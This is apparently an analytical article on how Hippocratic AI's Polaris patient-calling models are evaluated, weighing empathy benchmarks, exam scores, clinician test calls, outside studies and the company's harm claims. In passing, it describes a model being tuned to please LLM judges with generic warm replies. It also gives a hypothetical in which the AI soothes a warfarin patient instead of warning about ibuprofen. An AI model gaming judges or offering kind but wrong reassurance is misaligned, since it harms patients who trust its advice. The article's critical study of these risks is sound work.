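Both humans and LLMs served as judges. The LLMs also scored five qualities: sounding like a thoughtful person, empathy, attunement (responding to the details of what the person said), resonance (moving the conversation forward), and task-following (which includes respecting safety and role limits).

| | GPT-5 | Polaris 4.0 | Best human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding human | 62.9 | 79.1 | 52.6 | 40.9 |
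| Empathy | 68.9 | 78.7 | 50.7 | 41.1 |
| Attunement | 91.3 | 77.2 | 51.2 | 50.7 |
| Resonance | 74.7 | 85.9 | 51.9 | 46.0 |
| Task-following | 89.5 | 71.3 | 55.5 | 63.9 |
| Overall win rate | 85.9% | 80.1% | 53.0% | 48.5% |

GPT-5, a general-purpose model, came first overall and Polaris second. A separate rating based on the same kind of comparison puts them almost level, with GPT-5 expected to win about 51% of direct contests. Polaris had the highest empathy score of any system. Staying within its role matters at least as much for a system that calls patients, but Polaris's weakest result was on task-following, where GPT-5 led by 18 points.

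The overall win rates come from the LLM judges, which agreed with human judges in 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as two humans agreed with each other (79.5%). In ambiguous cases, agreement between humans and LLMs fell to 61.3%. When they disagreed, the LLMs tended to prefer warm but generic replies, like "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." A model tuned to score well with these judges could end up giving such replies to everyone.

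Human judges also preferred the models' replies, choosing them in 46.8% of comparisons and the human replies in 35.8%. But the human replies came from crowd workers and clinicians with a limit of about 40 words, so the comparison is a poor test of what a good nurse can do over a whole conversation. The human writers also used a wider range of approaches. With an angry person, they more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models kept reassuring.

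The company itself reports these results more selectively. In the main table of *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) compare Polaris only with GPT-4o. They also rename the qualities, and attunement, on which GPT-5 won by 14 points, becomes "Emotional De-escalation". In the text they call attunement one of Polaris's two strongest qualities, although it ranks fourth among Polaris's five scores.

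They chose GPT-4o because developers of voice agents commonly use it, and they argue that most other high-scoring models are too slow for a telephone call. This is a good argument against OpenAI's o3, which scored nearly as well as Polaris but took almost 14 seconds to start answering. It is weaker against GPT-5, which took about 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.4 for Polaris and a target of 0.5. The judges read only text, so neither speed nor tone of voice affected the scores.

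Iyer and colleagues recommend that nobody use HEART scores in marketing without documenting the test conditions and the human comparison. Hippocratic AI now reports HEART results on its product benchmark page. It explains the method there, including that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picks the winner, but the comparison table has no column for humans.

### From bedside manner to "bedside intuition"

The company's latest claim about bedside manner is that Polaris 6 Ultra has "bedside intuition." *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) describes how the model silently plans its next sentence while the patient is still hearing the current one. The plan includes an estimate of how resistant the patient feels, and the model adjusts its pace accordingly without an audible pause. Its speech also includes breaths and sighs. Clinicians can look up each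 planning decision afterwards, which should make mistakes easier to trace.

Most of the published evidence is about things other than bedside manner. The model starts its first sentence within 278 milliseconds and pronounces 90% of 629 difficult drug names correctly, compared with 75% for leading commercial systems. Its score on the company's internal healthcare benchmark rose 18 points, with particular gains in passing calls to nurses and switching languages. In 2,778 calls that clinicians reviewed, misheard medications or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls.

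Patients benefit when the system mishears fewer medications, but these figures don't show that the model identifies patients' feelings correctly, or that patients feel better understood when it does. One could test this by having patients talk to the system with the silent planning switched on or off, without telling them which, and asking them afterwards how well it understood them.

### A kind answer that is wrong

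"Bedside manner" can mean that a reply sounds kind, that a patient comes to trust the caller over a whole conversation, or that the patient is better off afterwards. HEART measured how replies sound, and the 2023 scores probably did the same. Iyer and colleagues note that they measured perceived empathy, not how supported anyone felt. The nurses in the 2024 study judged whole conversations, but they were acting as patients.

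Ratings from real patients come closer to testing bedside manner. In a pilot at WellSpan Health, a hospital system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, the AI contacted 1,627 people who had signed up for help preparing for a colonoscopy. According to Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 460 of them rated how likely they were to recommend it, and the average was 8.65 out of 10. Only 31% of the people contacted completed a full conversation, so those who disliked the calls may be missing from the average. Ratings were above 9 for calls about mammograms, but those calls told patients that their results were normal, which may have raised the ratings.

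The company found that each time the AI brought up something from an earlier call, the conversation ran about two and a half minutes longer, while satisfaction stayed the same. Neither call length nor satisfaction measures whether the extra time helped anyone's health.

There is a good case for treating bedside manner as part of safety. A patient who feels lectured may not admit to skipping pills, or may hang up before mentioning chest pain. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues argue that tone affects what patients disclose and whether they follow advice.

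By the same argument, a wrong answer is more dangerous when it is kind. In one test case on the company's benchmark page, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, is thinking of buying ibuprofen because it helps a neighbour. The AI should warn that the combination greatly increases the risk of bleeding. If it instead sympathised with the patient's pain, asked after the neighbour and praised the patient for finding a solution, its reply could score well on all five of the 2023 measures. It might even score higher than the correct reply on ease, since a warning about bleeding is alarming.

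HEART would not reliably catch the mistake either. Its task-following score covers safety and role limits, but by design it excludes conversations that require clinical expertise. Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues did better in 2024 by asking the nurses and physicians separately whether the advice was incorrect or harmful. A patient at home usually can't tell whether advice is wrong, and she is less likely to check it the more she trusts the voice on the phone.

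## What exam scores say about safety with patients

In 2023, two academics objected to treating exam scores as a sign that a model is ready for patients. Curt Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, pointed out that exams are designed for people with training and clinical experience. David Sontag, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that a model must also decline to answer in some situations, such as when the patient should call 911.

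Langlotz's objection concerns what examiners can assume about human candidates. A nursing exam doesn't need to test whether a candidate would notice that a caller sounds short of breath, because someone who has worked on hospital wards has almost certainly learned to. People who know which drugs interact tend to have many other skills, so a written test can indicate a wide range of abilities. An LLM may have learned the drug interactions without those other skills. A score of 88.6% on the nursing exam is therefore weaker evidence of wider ability in the launch model than it would be in a nursing graduate.

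Sontag objects to the format of multiple-choice exams. They always offer an answer to pick, and if wrong answers lose no points, the best strategy is to answer every question, even by guessing. On a phone call with a patient, the best choice may be to stop and get a nurse. How sure a system should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and handing over the call does neither, the system should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

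The launch model answered 91.1% of the pharmacist questions correctly. A model with that score might be quite safe if it flagged the questions it would get wrong and passed them to a pharmacist, but not if it answered every question with equal confidence.

An exam question about an emergency might describe chest pain and offer "call 911" as one of the options. Whoever wrote the question has already picked out the important symptom and listed the right response. But a real caller may mention a heavy feeling in her chest halfway through a conversation about her pills.

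### From written cases to conversations

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models diagnose patients when they have to ask for the facts. Its framework, CRAFT-MD, used 2,000 case descriptions from primary care and 12 medical specialties. The model being tested interviewed another LLM, which played the patient and answered in everyday language, and then made a diagnosis. A third LLM graded the diagnosis, and human experts reviewed the results.

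Harvard Medical School reports that all four models tested did well on exam-style questions and worse in conversation. The models often failed to ask the right questions, missed important information and had trouble putting scattered details together. They were also less accurate when they had to name a diagnosis without a list of options. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports the same kind of drop with neurosurgical board questions, and notes that gathering the information challenges people as well as LLMs.

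The CRAFT-MD models are now several generations old, and newer systems are much better at taking histories. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study the company published in Science that month. Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47%. So poor history-taking is not a permanent flaw of LLMs. But these were diagnostic tasks, which Hippocratic AI rules out for its own agents, and the simulated cases didn't include patients who get confused or forget to mention that they take a blood thinner.

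### What real users did with the same models

Ordinary people using LLMs did far worse than the LLMs did alone in a randomised trial led from Oxford (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

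| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the LLMs | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| LLMs playing patients and using the LLMs | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who weren't assigned an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who were, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

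Some of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out relevant information, and in nine of those the user never added more. Some came from what people did with the replies. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but far fewer users put one in their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

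To check whether exam questions could have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 licensing-style questions from MedQA on the same conditions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to that of real users, which is a reason for caution about CRAFT-MD too.

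The models date from 2024, and the participants weren't ill. The participants also had to start the conversation and decide what to ask, whereas Hippocratic AI's agents phone the patient and work through a list of objectives. That should make missing information less of a problem, but the agent still depends on what the patient chooses to tell it.

### Whether better scores mean less harm

Exam scores could still be a useful sign of safety if models with higher scores gave less harmful advice. Wu and colleagues tested this with NOHARM, their benchmark of real requests for specialist advice. They listed 4,249 possible actions for 100 cases, and three physicians rated each action for benefit and harm. A model makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out a necessary one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

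In the first version of the study, with 31 models, safety had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Each leaves about 60% of the variation in safety unexplained. Safety had no significant correlation with MedQA, perhaps partly because recent models all score near the top, so their scores vary little. If so, a lead of a few points on MedQA is even weaker evidence that a model is safer.

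About 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. A multiple-choice exam can't easily detect such omissions because it lists the right action among the options.

In the 2026 version of the study, giving no advice produced more potential harm than any LLM did, so these results don't mean that patients would be better off without the models. In the earlier version, the best model scored 9.7 points higher on safety than ten internal medicine physicians working without AI. The harm rates also describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, and Wu and colleagues warn that their automatic grader was strict about omissions.

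Studies that use patients' own questions are closer to Hippocratic AI's business than exams are. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a proposal for grading harm automatically, cites an evaluation in which physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. According to Stanford HAI, a review in JAMA found that only 5% of evaluations of healthcare LLMs used real patient data and that most relied on standardised exams.

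Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, argued with colleagues in the journal NEJM AI that exam benchmarks are a distraction. She told Science News that exams are popular because they are "the most available medical tests out there", and that even for real doctors the questions don't show how well they actually perform. The article also objects that the usual tests cover what physicians know and neglect what nurses and other staff know. Hippocratic AI had a good answer to that objection because its 114 tests covered many professions, but none of those tests involved a conversation.

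There is still a case for exams as a minimum requirement. Stanford HAI likens judging a model by its exam scores to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. But learner drivers still have to take that test, because someone who doesn't know the rules shouldn't be on the road. Exams are easy to repeat and have agreed answers. A model that gets drug interactions wrong in writing is unlikely to get them right on the phone, so a low score can be a good reason to stop, unless the model was just refusing to answer or ignoring the required format. A high score is a reason to move to harder tests, which is roughly what Hippocratic AI meant when it called exams necessary but not sufficient.

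### Hippocratic AI changes the test

The company later ran harder tests. In their 2024 study, Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues also asked the nurses and physicians who played patients on the phone to judge the advice. These raters found nothing incorrect in 96.9% of cases for the AI, compared with 81.2% for human nurses. Nurse raters reported potential severe harm in 0.04% of the AI's cases and physician raters in 0.15%, compared with 0% for the human nurses.

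The severe-harm figures probably come from two calls. One call in about 2,800 is 0.04%, and one in about 680 is 0.15%. Those two totals add up to roughly the 3,475 conversations in the study. The company later gave an overall rate of 0.06% for this version of Polaris, which also matches two calls out of 3,475.

The nurses' 0% severe-error rate doesn't show that they were safer, because only 60 people rated them. Even 100 calls without a severe error would be compatible with a true rate of 3%. The 16-point gap in incorrect advice is harder to dismiss, although the nurses' figure there also comes from those 60 raters.

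*Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) describes how the company expanded this into a system of test calls. Clinicians play patients, talk to the AI and flag errors. The company's own nurses review each flag, and physicians decide the cases the nurses can't settle. By April 2025, 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians had made 307,038 calls, an average of about 49 each.

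The table combines Bhimani's figures with those that Hippocratic AI published on its website in 2026 for Polaris 6.0. Bhimani lists the harm rates without labels, but they presumably belong to the first three versions of Polaris in order:

| Version | Correct advice | Potential minor harm | Potential severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Polaris | about 80% | – | – |
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
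| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 6.0 | 99.90% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The first row is the most relevant to the 2023 claims. Bhimani doesn't identify the model, but it may well be the launch model or a closely related one. If so, a model that had beaten GPT-4 on 105 tests gave correct advice only about 80% of the time when clinicians called it. That would be strong evidence, from the company itself, that the exam scores hadn't shown the model was ready for patients.

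Between Polaris 1.0 and 2.0, correct advice became more common, but potential severe harm also rose, from 0.06% to 0.10%. These events are so rare that the rise could be due to chance, or the company may have fixed many small errors but few dangerous ones.

### What the test calls add

By 2026, Hippocratic AI was writing on its website that most AI vendors "test on academic benchmarks", whereas it tests what an agent actually says to a patient. The criticism also applies to the company's own launch, when it introduced itself with 114 benchmarks and exams, but the change was an improvement. A test call covers a whole spoken conversation with the product, including anything it mishears, and a clinician can notice a dangerous answer that no exam writer thought of. Human graders are also an advantage, since *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which LLM judges showed almost no agreement on absolute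 scores.

Outside research also offers some support for Polaris's design. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's advice can reduce harm, as long as a strong model does the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, so it would be useful to know how different Polaris's specialist models are from the main one.

The weakness of the test calls is that nurses play the patients. A nurse knows which symptoms matter, and she has a written scenario in front of her. Many of the people in the Oxford trial left out something important even though they also had a written scenario. Thomas Dinsmore, a writer on machine learning, made a related complaint in *No Bots Please* in 2025: "Conspicuously missing from the panel: real patients". Telecare Aware's *Are Hippocratic AI and AI "nurses" the wave of the future* found the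 company's recorded demonstrations warm and convincing, but noted that none of the "patients" said anything unexpected or talked about multiple conditions.

Dinsmore also argued that nobody can trust a vendor to benchmark its own product, and that independent benchmarks are impossible for a proprietary model like Polaris. He is a hostile critic who ends by hoping the company fails, but his first point is reasonable, because Hippocratic AI runs the test calls, has its own nurses review the flagged errors first, and publishes the results. His second point is wrong, because Wu and colleagues tested proprietary clinical tools by asking the companies for access, and typed in some of the cases by hand. Hippocratic AI could give an outside group a phone number and let it publish whatever it found.

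### "Zero incidents of harm"

On its website in 2026, Hippocratic AI reports more than 323 million patient interactions, more than 775,000 test calls by 7,700 clinicians, and "zero" incidents of harm since the company began. The patient interactions address part of Dinsmore's complaint because they involve real patients, but it is hard to know what "zero" means.

The company sorts test calls into correct, wrong but harmless, minor harm, severe harm and death. It doesn't define harm alongside the figures or explain whether an omission counts. An agent could chat pleasantly with a heart patient about medication and say only correct things, but never ask about the swelling in the patient's legs. In NOHARM, omissions made up most of the severe errors.

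Harm is also hard to detect after a real call. Suppose an agent fails to warn a patient on warfarin about ibuprofen, and she goes to hospital with internal bleeding four days later. Her doctors will probably record the drugs but may never hear about the call. The company would count this as an incident only if someone connected the bleeding to the call. A count of zero could mean that no patient was harmed or that nobody reported harm to the company. The second is more plausible across 323 million interactions with many people who are already ill.

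The test calls can't settle this either. A rate that rounds to 0.00% can be anything below one in 20,000. If the same rate applied to every real interaction, as many as 16,000 could be harmful. Many interactions are probably simple reminders with little room for error, so the true number should be much lower, but it may not be zero. Hippocratic AI also claims that its live interactions confirm its simulated test results, but gives no error rate from real calls with that claim.

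The website has one figure that bears directly on Sontag's objection. The company reports that its agents have "appropriately" passed more than 31,000 patients to nursing care, about one for every 10,000 interactions. This shows that the agents can hand over a call, which no exam score could show. Judging how well they do it would also require knowing how many patients should have reached a nurse but didn't.

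Sergei Polevikov, another critic, looked at the nurses who take over in these handovers. The title of his long article describes human nurses at $45 an hour "babysitting" AI nurses at $9 an hour. According to Telecare Aware's summary, he also questions whether what the company sells is real, and the outlet adds its own warning that the company's releases contain many numbers that nobody can verify. Bhimani writes that more than 95% of patient calls can run without human help, which partly answers Polevikov. But the babysitting is an objection to the product's economics. Nurses on standby make the product safer, and a company that responded to the objection by cutting their number would make it more dangerous.

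Shah defends the company mostly by pointing to its restraint. In his 2026 interview with NEJM AI Grand Rounds, he describes delaying a launch while his team tested safety, and building several safeguards into each conversation. He also recounts a hospice-related use in which the technology gave families less emotional support than they needed. Hippocratic AI now excludes hospice care, along with mental health disorders and children under two. The hospice case is better evidence of the company's caution than any of its percentages, because the company recognised a failure of bedside manner and acted on it.

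Patients' outcomes would be better evidence of safety than any of these figures. Hippocratic AI lists some on its website, including fewer hospital readmissions, but these are the company's own reports of its customers' results. A hospital could test the claim by randomly assigning newly discharged patients to a call from the AI, a call from a nurse or no call. Researchers with no stake in the company could then count emergency visits, medication errors and deaths over the next month. They would also catch omissions, because a patient the AI should have told to call 911 would appear in the hospital's records even if nobody had flagged the call.
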